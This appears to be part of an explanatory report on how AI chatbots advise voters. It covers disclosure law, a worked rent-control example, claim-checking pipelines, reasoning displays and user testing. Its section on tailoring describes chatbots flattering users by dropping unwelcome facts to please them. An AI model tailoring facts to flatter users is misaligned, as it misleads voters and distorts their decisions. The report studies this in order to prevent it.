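The order could still affect the answers voters get, because a company may train one model for both the government and the public. According to Briefly, the federal government is the technology industry's biggest customer, which puts pressure on AI companies to prove their models are neutral. The Decoder describes Anthropic's work on even-handedness as a response to political demands. Anthropic may also have wanted a model that both sides trust, and the two motives are hard to separate from outside. No rule described here requires a company to tell users when it has changed its model's political answers to satisfy a government customer.

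### Referring voters to official sites

Developers have also made voluntary commitments for particular elections. For the 2024 US election, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would direct people with certain questions about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Anthropic pointed people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting information service. Before the 2026 midterms, Google replaced many of its written election summaries with lists of links.

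These referrals cover voting procedures, such as Arizona's signature deadline, but not the choice between candidates. A company can also withdraw a voluntary referral at any time.

### Which disclosures the rules leave out

| | Developers' own rules | EU AI Act, Article 50 chatbot notice | EU political advertising regulation (not chatbots) | US federal purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | OpenAI: citations "when appropriate" (2025) | Not required | Not required | No duty to cite sources in answers |
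| Reasoning | OpenAI: hidden, possibly summarised (2025). Anthropic: should reflect the real reasons | Not required | Only the logic of targeting, if personal data are used | No duty to show reasoning to users |
| Limits | OpenAI: be clear about limits and uncertainty. Anthropic: be open about confidence | Not required | Not required | Models should acknowledge uncertainty; agencies get documentation |
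| Purpose | OpenAI publishes its own rules, but other developers' instructions can stay hidden (2025) | Only that the system is an AI | Sponsor's name, and targeting criteria if personal data are used | Agencies can ask for the system prompt; users have no such right |

None of these laws entitles a chatbot user to see the sources or reasoning behind an answer, and even the developers' rules don't require support for each claim.

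The gap in disclosure of purpose would be easier to close, since the EU already requires political advertisers to name their sponsors and US agencies can ask to see a system prompt. A similar rule for reasoning would be harder to write because, even if a law required companies to display a reasoning trace, neither a regulator nor a user could tell from the trace alone, with current methods, whether it faithfully reflected the system's reasoning.

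## How can these needs be built into an answer and its interface?

The law leaves the disclosure of sources and reasoning almost entirely to developers, so a company that wants to meet users' needs has to design for those needs itself. Suppose a voter asks the company's chatbot, "Should I vote for the rent control measure?"

The chatbot first has to work out which measure she means. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposition 33, the rent control statewide ballot measure, is rejected* (2024) describes a California measure that would have let cities and counties pass stricter rent control laws. A Massachusetts proposal for 2026 would have capped yearly rent increases statewide at 5% or inflation, whichever is lower, according to Mintz, a law firm that represented its opponents. But CBS News reports that in June the state's highest court barred the proposal from the November ballot because it exempted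 religious facilities. The ruling also ended the pressure for a compromise between advocates, lawmakers and developers, according to Axios' *Massachusetts high court rejects rent control ballot question* (2026). A chatbot relying on articles from that spring could give a Massachusetts voter well-sourced advice about a question that wasn't on her ballot.

The example here uses an imaginary city's Measure R, which has the same cap as the Massachusetts proposal, but the research on rent control is real.

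### Improving a bare recommendation

The simplest answer is 13 words long:

> Vote no. Rent control reduces the supply of housing and drives up rents.

The voter can read this in seconds, but she can't check it or tell whose interests it puts first. A better version separates the facts from the values:

> Measure R would limit yearly rent increases to 5% or inflation, whichever is lower. It would probably help current tenants stay in their homes, but leave fewer homes for people who want to rent later. How you vote depends partly on which of these matters more to you.

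This helps people who want to make up their own minds and shows them which part of the answer could be wrong. The evidence for it is indirect, mainly that people on both sides approve of balanced answers. Doing this adds 35 words and removes the clear verdict that someone like Mia Taylor wanted.

The second sentence still has no source. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, studied a 1994 change in San Francisco's law, so the chatbot could replace its forecast with their findings:

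> After San Francisco expanded rent control in 1994, covered tenants were more likely to stay at their addresses, while covered landlords cut the rental housing they offered by 15%.

When the voter taps either half of the sentence, she sees the passage that supports it, such as "reduce rental housing supplies by 15 percent", so she doesn't have to search a long paper. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. The studies didn't test quotations, but a short excerpt should also make checking easier. The visible answer grows by only 10 words. The main risk is that an excerpt can leave out important context, so the chatbot needs excerpts for both the benefit to tenants and the loss of housing.

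Next, the voter needs the strongest case on each side:

> The strongest case for it is that tenants can stay near their jobs and schools without fearing a sudden rent increase. The strongest case against it is that some landlords will sell or redevelop, so people looking for a home will have less choice and may pay more.

In one small experiment, two-sided explanations worked well when the AI's answer was wrong, but someone still has to choose the arguments. A literature review can help by making it harder to pick only the studies that suit one side. The economist Konstantin Kholodilin's review of rent control covers more than 112 studies. Of the 60 that looked at rents in controlled homes, 53 found that rents fell, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research* (2026) reports that 12 of the 16 studies on the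 supply of rental homes found a negative effect. Campaigns for and against rent control can therefore both find support in the same review. The chatbot should link to the review itself, since the institute is a free-market think tank.

Some facts support both sides of a debate. Before Massachusetts voters abolished rent control in 1994, controlled homes typically rented for at least 40% less than similar ones nearby, and afterwards the decontrolled properties rose 45% in value, according to Brookings' *What does economic evidence tell us about the effects of rent control?*. Supporters of rent control can cite these figures to show how much tenants saved, and opponents can cite them to show how much owners lost.

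The chatbot should then say what it doesn't know:

> I found no forecast of how Measure R would affect this city. San Francisco's results may not carry over.

Kholodilin also cautions in *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research* that the review is "very far from delivering a complete picture" of the net effects. The limit statement is 19 words long and may make the chatbot seem less capable, but it could also remind the voter that she can leave the question blank. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong.

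Finally, the chatbot can replace the sentence "How you vote depends partly on which of these matters more to you" with something more useful:

> This evidence favors a yes vote if you care most about current tenants and a no vote if you care most about people still looking for a home.

The finished answer is 141 words, about as long as the answers in PARETO. It gives the voter advice that fits her values without guessing what they are, but she has to do more of the work.

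A slider could help a voter who cares about both groups. Suppose the chatbot scores Measure R at +6 for current tenants and −4 for people looking for a home. If she gives current tenants a weight of w and the others a weight of 1 − w, the total is

6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4,

which favors a yes vote if w is above 0.4. With equal weights, she should vote yes. But if the harm to people looking for a home were −9, the threshold would be 0.6 and she should vote no. These scores are invented, and real ones would be rough estimates. The slider should therefore show how far the threshold could move, or it will make a guess look like a calculation.

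### Checking claims before the user sees them

Most of this depends on work the voter doesn't see. The case for that work comes mainly from the faults auditors have found in chatbots' answers, because experiments so far have mostly tested what appears on the screen.

Building these needs into an answer starts with a published rule for choosing sources. For Measure R, the rule could require the official text for what the measure does, the city's estimate for its cost, research reviews for its likely effects, and each campaign's own statement for its arguments. This would help both users who trust authorities and those who want to hear from all sides. The rule should also require the latest version of each source and a label for any source with an interest in the outcome. For example, Mintz is a reasonable source for the wording of the Massachusetts cap, but readers should know that it worked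 for the opponents.

The system then checks each claim:

1. It splits the draft answer into separate factual claims.
2. It finds the passage that is supposed to support each one.
3. A second model compares the numbers, the people or places covered, the date and the degree of certainty.
4. If the claim fails, the system corrects it and checks it again, or leaves it out.

Suppose the draft includes the claim "Rent control cut San Francisco's rental housing by 15%." The number matches the passage, but the passage is about landlords whose buildings came under rent control, not the whole city. The claim fails the check, so the system corrects it.

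A claim that rent control raised rents across the city by 5.1% is harder to judge. The summary of an earlier version of the paper by Diamond and colleagues says that the loss of housing caused this increase, but the published summary says only that the loss "likely drove up market rents". A checker that accepts any supporting passage would approve the stronger claim. A better checker would use the published version and keep the word "likely".

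Any checker will miss some wrong claims and reject some correct ones. Suppose 30 of 100 draft claims are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the 70 correct ones. Users would see 63 correct claims and 6 wrong ones, so the error rate would fall from 30% to about 9%, but they would lose 7 correct claims. If most of those 7 were arguments for rent control, the checker would have made the answer more accurate but also more slanted. The team should count rejected claims by the side they support.

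Users may also differ in how they react when an AI withholds advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that sometimes gave no advice. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did get from the selective AI, while others tended to accept less. The selective AI withheld advice at random, so the quality of its advice can't explain the difference. Leaving one claim out of an answer is milder than giving no advice, but it could still put off the voters who know least about a measure.

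Checks also take time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Each time the wait for the first exchange doubled, visitors became 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Answers streamed as if someone were typing them won 57% of the votes that picked a winner, while the same text shown all at once won 29%, and voters more often called it incorrect. A company that holds an answer back for checking should probably still stream it afterwards, though streaming only makes the answer look better.

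The last part of the hidden work is a record for outside auditors. It should include the search queries, the pages found and rejected, the passage behind each claim, the result of each check, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Auditors could then look for missing evidence. But the record would also contain the voter's political priorities, so the company should remove details that identify her and ask her permission before sharing it.

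### Showing how the AI reached a number

Some claims come from a calculation, so a quotation can't fully support them. Suppose the voter pays $2,000 a month and inflation is 3%. The chatbot tells her that Measure R would limit next year's increase to $60 a month. She could point at "$60" to see that the cap is the lower of 5% and 3%, and that 3% of $2,000 is $60. If the chatbot had mistakenly used 5% and answered $100, this display would make the error easy to find.

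In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that stores each step and result in a table as it analyzes online shopping data. The chatbot links every number in its answer to the relevant cells, and users can hover over a number to see the steps behind it.

In one of two experiments, published in November 2026, 90 people rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate or unreliable) to +3 (very accurate or reliable). Four of the statements were wrong. One of these gave a figure for shoppers of all ages as if it covered only those aged 45 to 70, a mistake similar to the one about San Francisco's landlords.

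| Shown with each statement | Correct statements | Wrong statements | The chatbot's overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| Calculation steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 0.77 |

The steps and red highlighting worked very well, but the researchers had highlighted every error and no correct statements. A real checker will miss some errors, and users may trust those errors more because they aren't highlighted. The group that saw code had no highlighting, so the experiment can't show how much the steps helped on their own. It also measured only what people thought of the statements, not how they used them.

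The chatbot with red marks got the lowest rating for reliability. This was reasonable, since four of its ten statements were wrong, but a low rating gives companies a reason to avoid the feature. If a system finds an error in its own draft, it should correct it before anyone sees it. Red marks make more sense when a voter pastes in a campaign leaflet and asks whether its figures are right.

### Detail and readability

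More evidence can make an answer harder to use. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays on health care, social media regulation or gene editing with a chatbot's help. The sources appeared in a fold-out list, in cards that opened when hovered over, at the end of each reply, or in a sidebar next to the text they supported. The layout had no significant effect on trust.

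The sidebar did affect the essays' critical-thinking scores, which an AI assigned. Compared with the fold-out list, it lowered scores when there were few citations and raised them when there were many. The two designs break even at about 18 citations per conversation (0.36 ÷ 0.02, using the paper's rounded figures), and the average conversation had about 26. The answer on Measure R needs only a handful, so a sidebar would probably distract the voter. The participants also had to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason to look at the sources than most voters do.

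*ReTrace* presents longer reasoning as a diagram. An AI divides the reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarizes each one. Users can open a phase to read the original text. In a test reported in November 2025, 18 people each saw one trace as plain text and two as different kinds of diagram. The diagrams helped them summarize the model's approach and took less effort than plain text, and 17 people preferred a diagram.

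But people judged whether the answer was correct about equally well with every display (17, 17 and 16 out of 18). The problems were easy, so there was little room for improvement. The test therefore shows that a diagram can make reasoning easier to follow, but not that it helps people reject bad advice.

Few people open sources in everyday use, so the visible answer should include anything that could change the voter's decision. Excerpts, calculations and reasoning can go behind a tap. For example, the visible answer should include "San Francisco's results may not carry over" but not the paper's method.

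### Asking users to think first

Before answering, a chatbot could also ask the voter how she would vote or what matters most to her. Researchers call such prompts cognitive forcing functions. In an early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such prompts reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating.

*AI Watchdog*, however, cites a later study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such prompts failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

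*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that appeared after people had seen the AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest had no prompt.

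The researchers conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. People who got it accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who got the what-if question. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no prompt reduced overreliance significantly compared with having none. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who got it overrelied the most.

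So there is no good reason to make every voter take a quiz before she gets advice. Asking about her priorities is easier to justify, because the chatbot needs her answer to tell her which vote fits them. She should be able to skip the question and see both conclusions.

### Tailoring without flattery

Once the chatbot knows the voter's priorities, it may tell her what she wants to hear. The safest rule is to let priorities change the conclusion but not the facts it reports. A tenant and a landlord who ask about Measure R should both read that covered tenants stayed longer and that covered landlords offered less housing.

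Developers can test this by asking the same question with opposite priorities and comparing the factual sentences. They should also check that neither answer leaves out an unwelcome fact, such as the effect on supply. Keeping both conclusions in the answer also lets the voter see what would have led to different advice.

This conflicts with the usual way of improving a product. Users tend to trust flattering chatbots more, so a company that follows satisfaction ratings may gradually remove the sentences that challenge users.

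### Instructions and trade secrets

The voter would also benefit from knowing what the company has told the chatbot to do. Companies object that publishing these instructions helps competitors and people who want to get around safety rules. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so a company can run a chatbot without keeping them secret, but some instructions may still deserve protection.

A reasonable compromise is to publish every instruction that affects political answers, including the rule for choosing sources, the rule for balance, and any goal or sponsor. The company could keep its security filters private and let an independent auditor read the full instructions. Without the auditor, the company alone would decide which instructions count as political.

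Most users need only one sentence of disclosure, such as "This chatbot has been told to present both sides and not to recommend a vote unless you state your priorities." If a landlords' association runs the chatbot, the disclosure should include the association's name and the fact that it wants a no vote.

### How to test a design

A team should compare versions that differ in only one feature. If only one version has excerpts, both need the same text, delay and streaming. Otherwise the effect that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found could hide the effect of the excerpts.

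Participants should see right and wrong answers without knowing which are which. The errors should include an invented source, a distorted figure, an outdated rule and a one-sided selection of facts. If a design reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30%, the team needs about 350 judgments of wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It needs more if each person judges several answers. The team can use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, then reweight the results to match the chatbot's actual accuracy.

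The participants should include both supporters and opponents of the measure, and the planted errors should help each side equally often. Suppose people catch these shares of the errors:

| | Errors that favor yes | Errors that favor no |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 30% | 70% |
| Opponents | 70% | 30% |

The four figures, two of 70% and two of 30%, average 50%. If a new design raised both 70s to 90% and left the 30s unchanged, the average would rise to 60%, even though people had become better only at rejecting claims they already disliked. The team should therefore report all four figures and look for improvement in the lowest ones. It should also count how many of the facts each side expects appear in the answer.

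User ratings alone are not enough to evaluate an AI advice system. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some didn't discuss it. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. A test of voting advice should record whether people change their choice, whether the choice fits the priorities they stated earlier, and what they remember a week later. "I don't know" should be an option, so that the team can see whether the chatbot is pushing undecided people into an answer.

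The final test should take place during ordinary use. The team should repeat it whenever the model, the search system or the instructions change, and shortly before an election, when court rulings and new deadlines can make a previously correct answer wrong.
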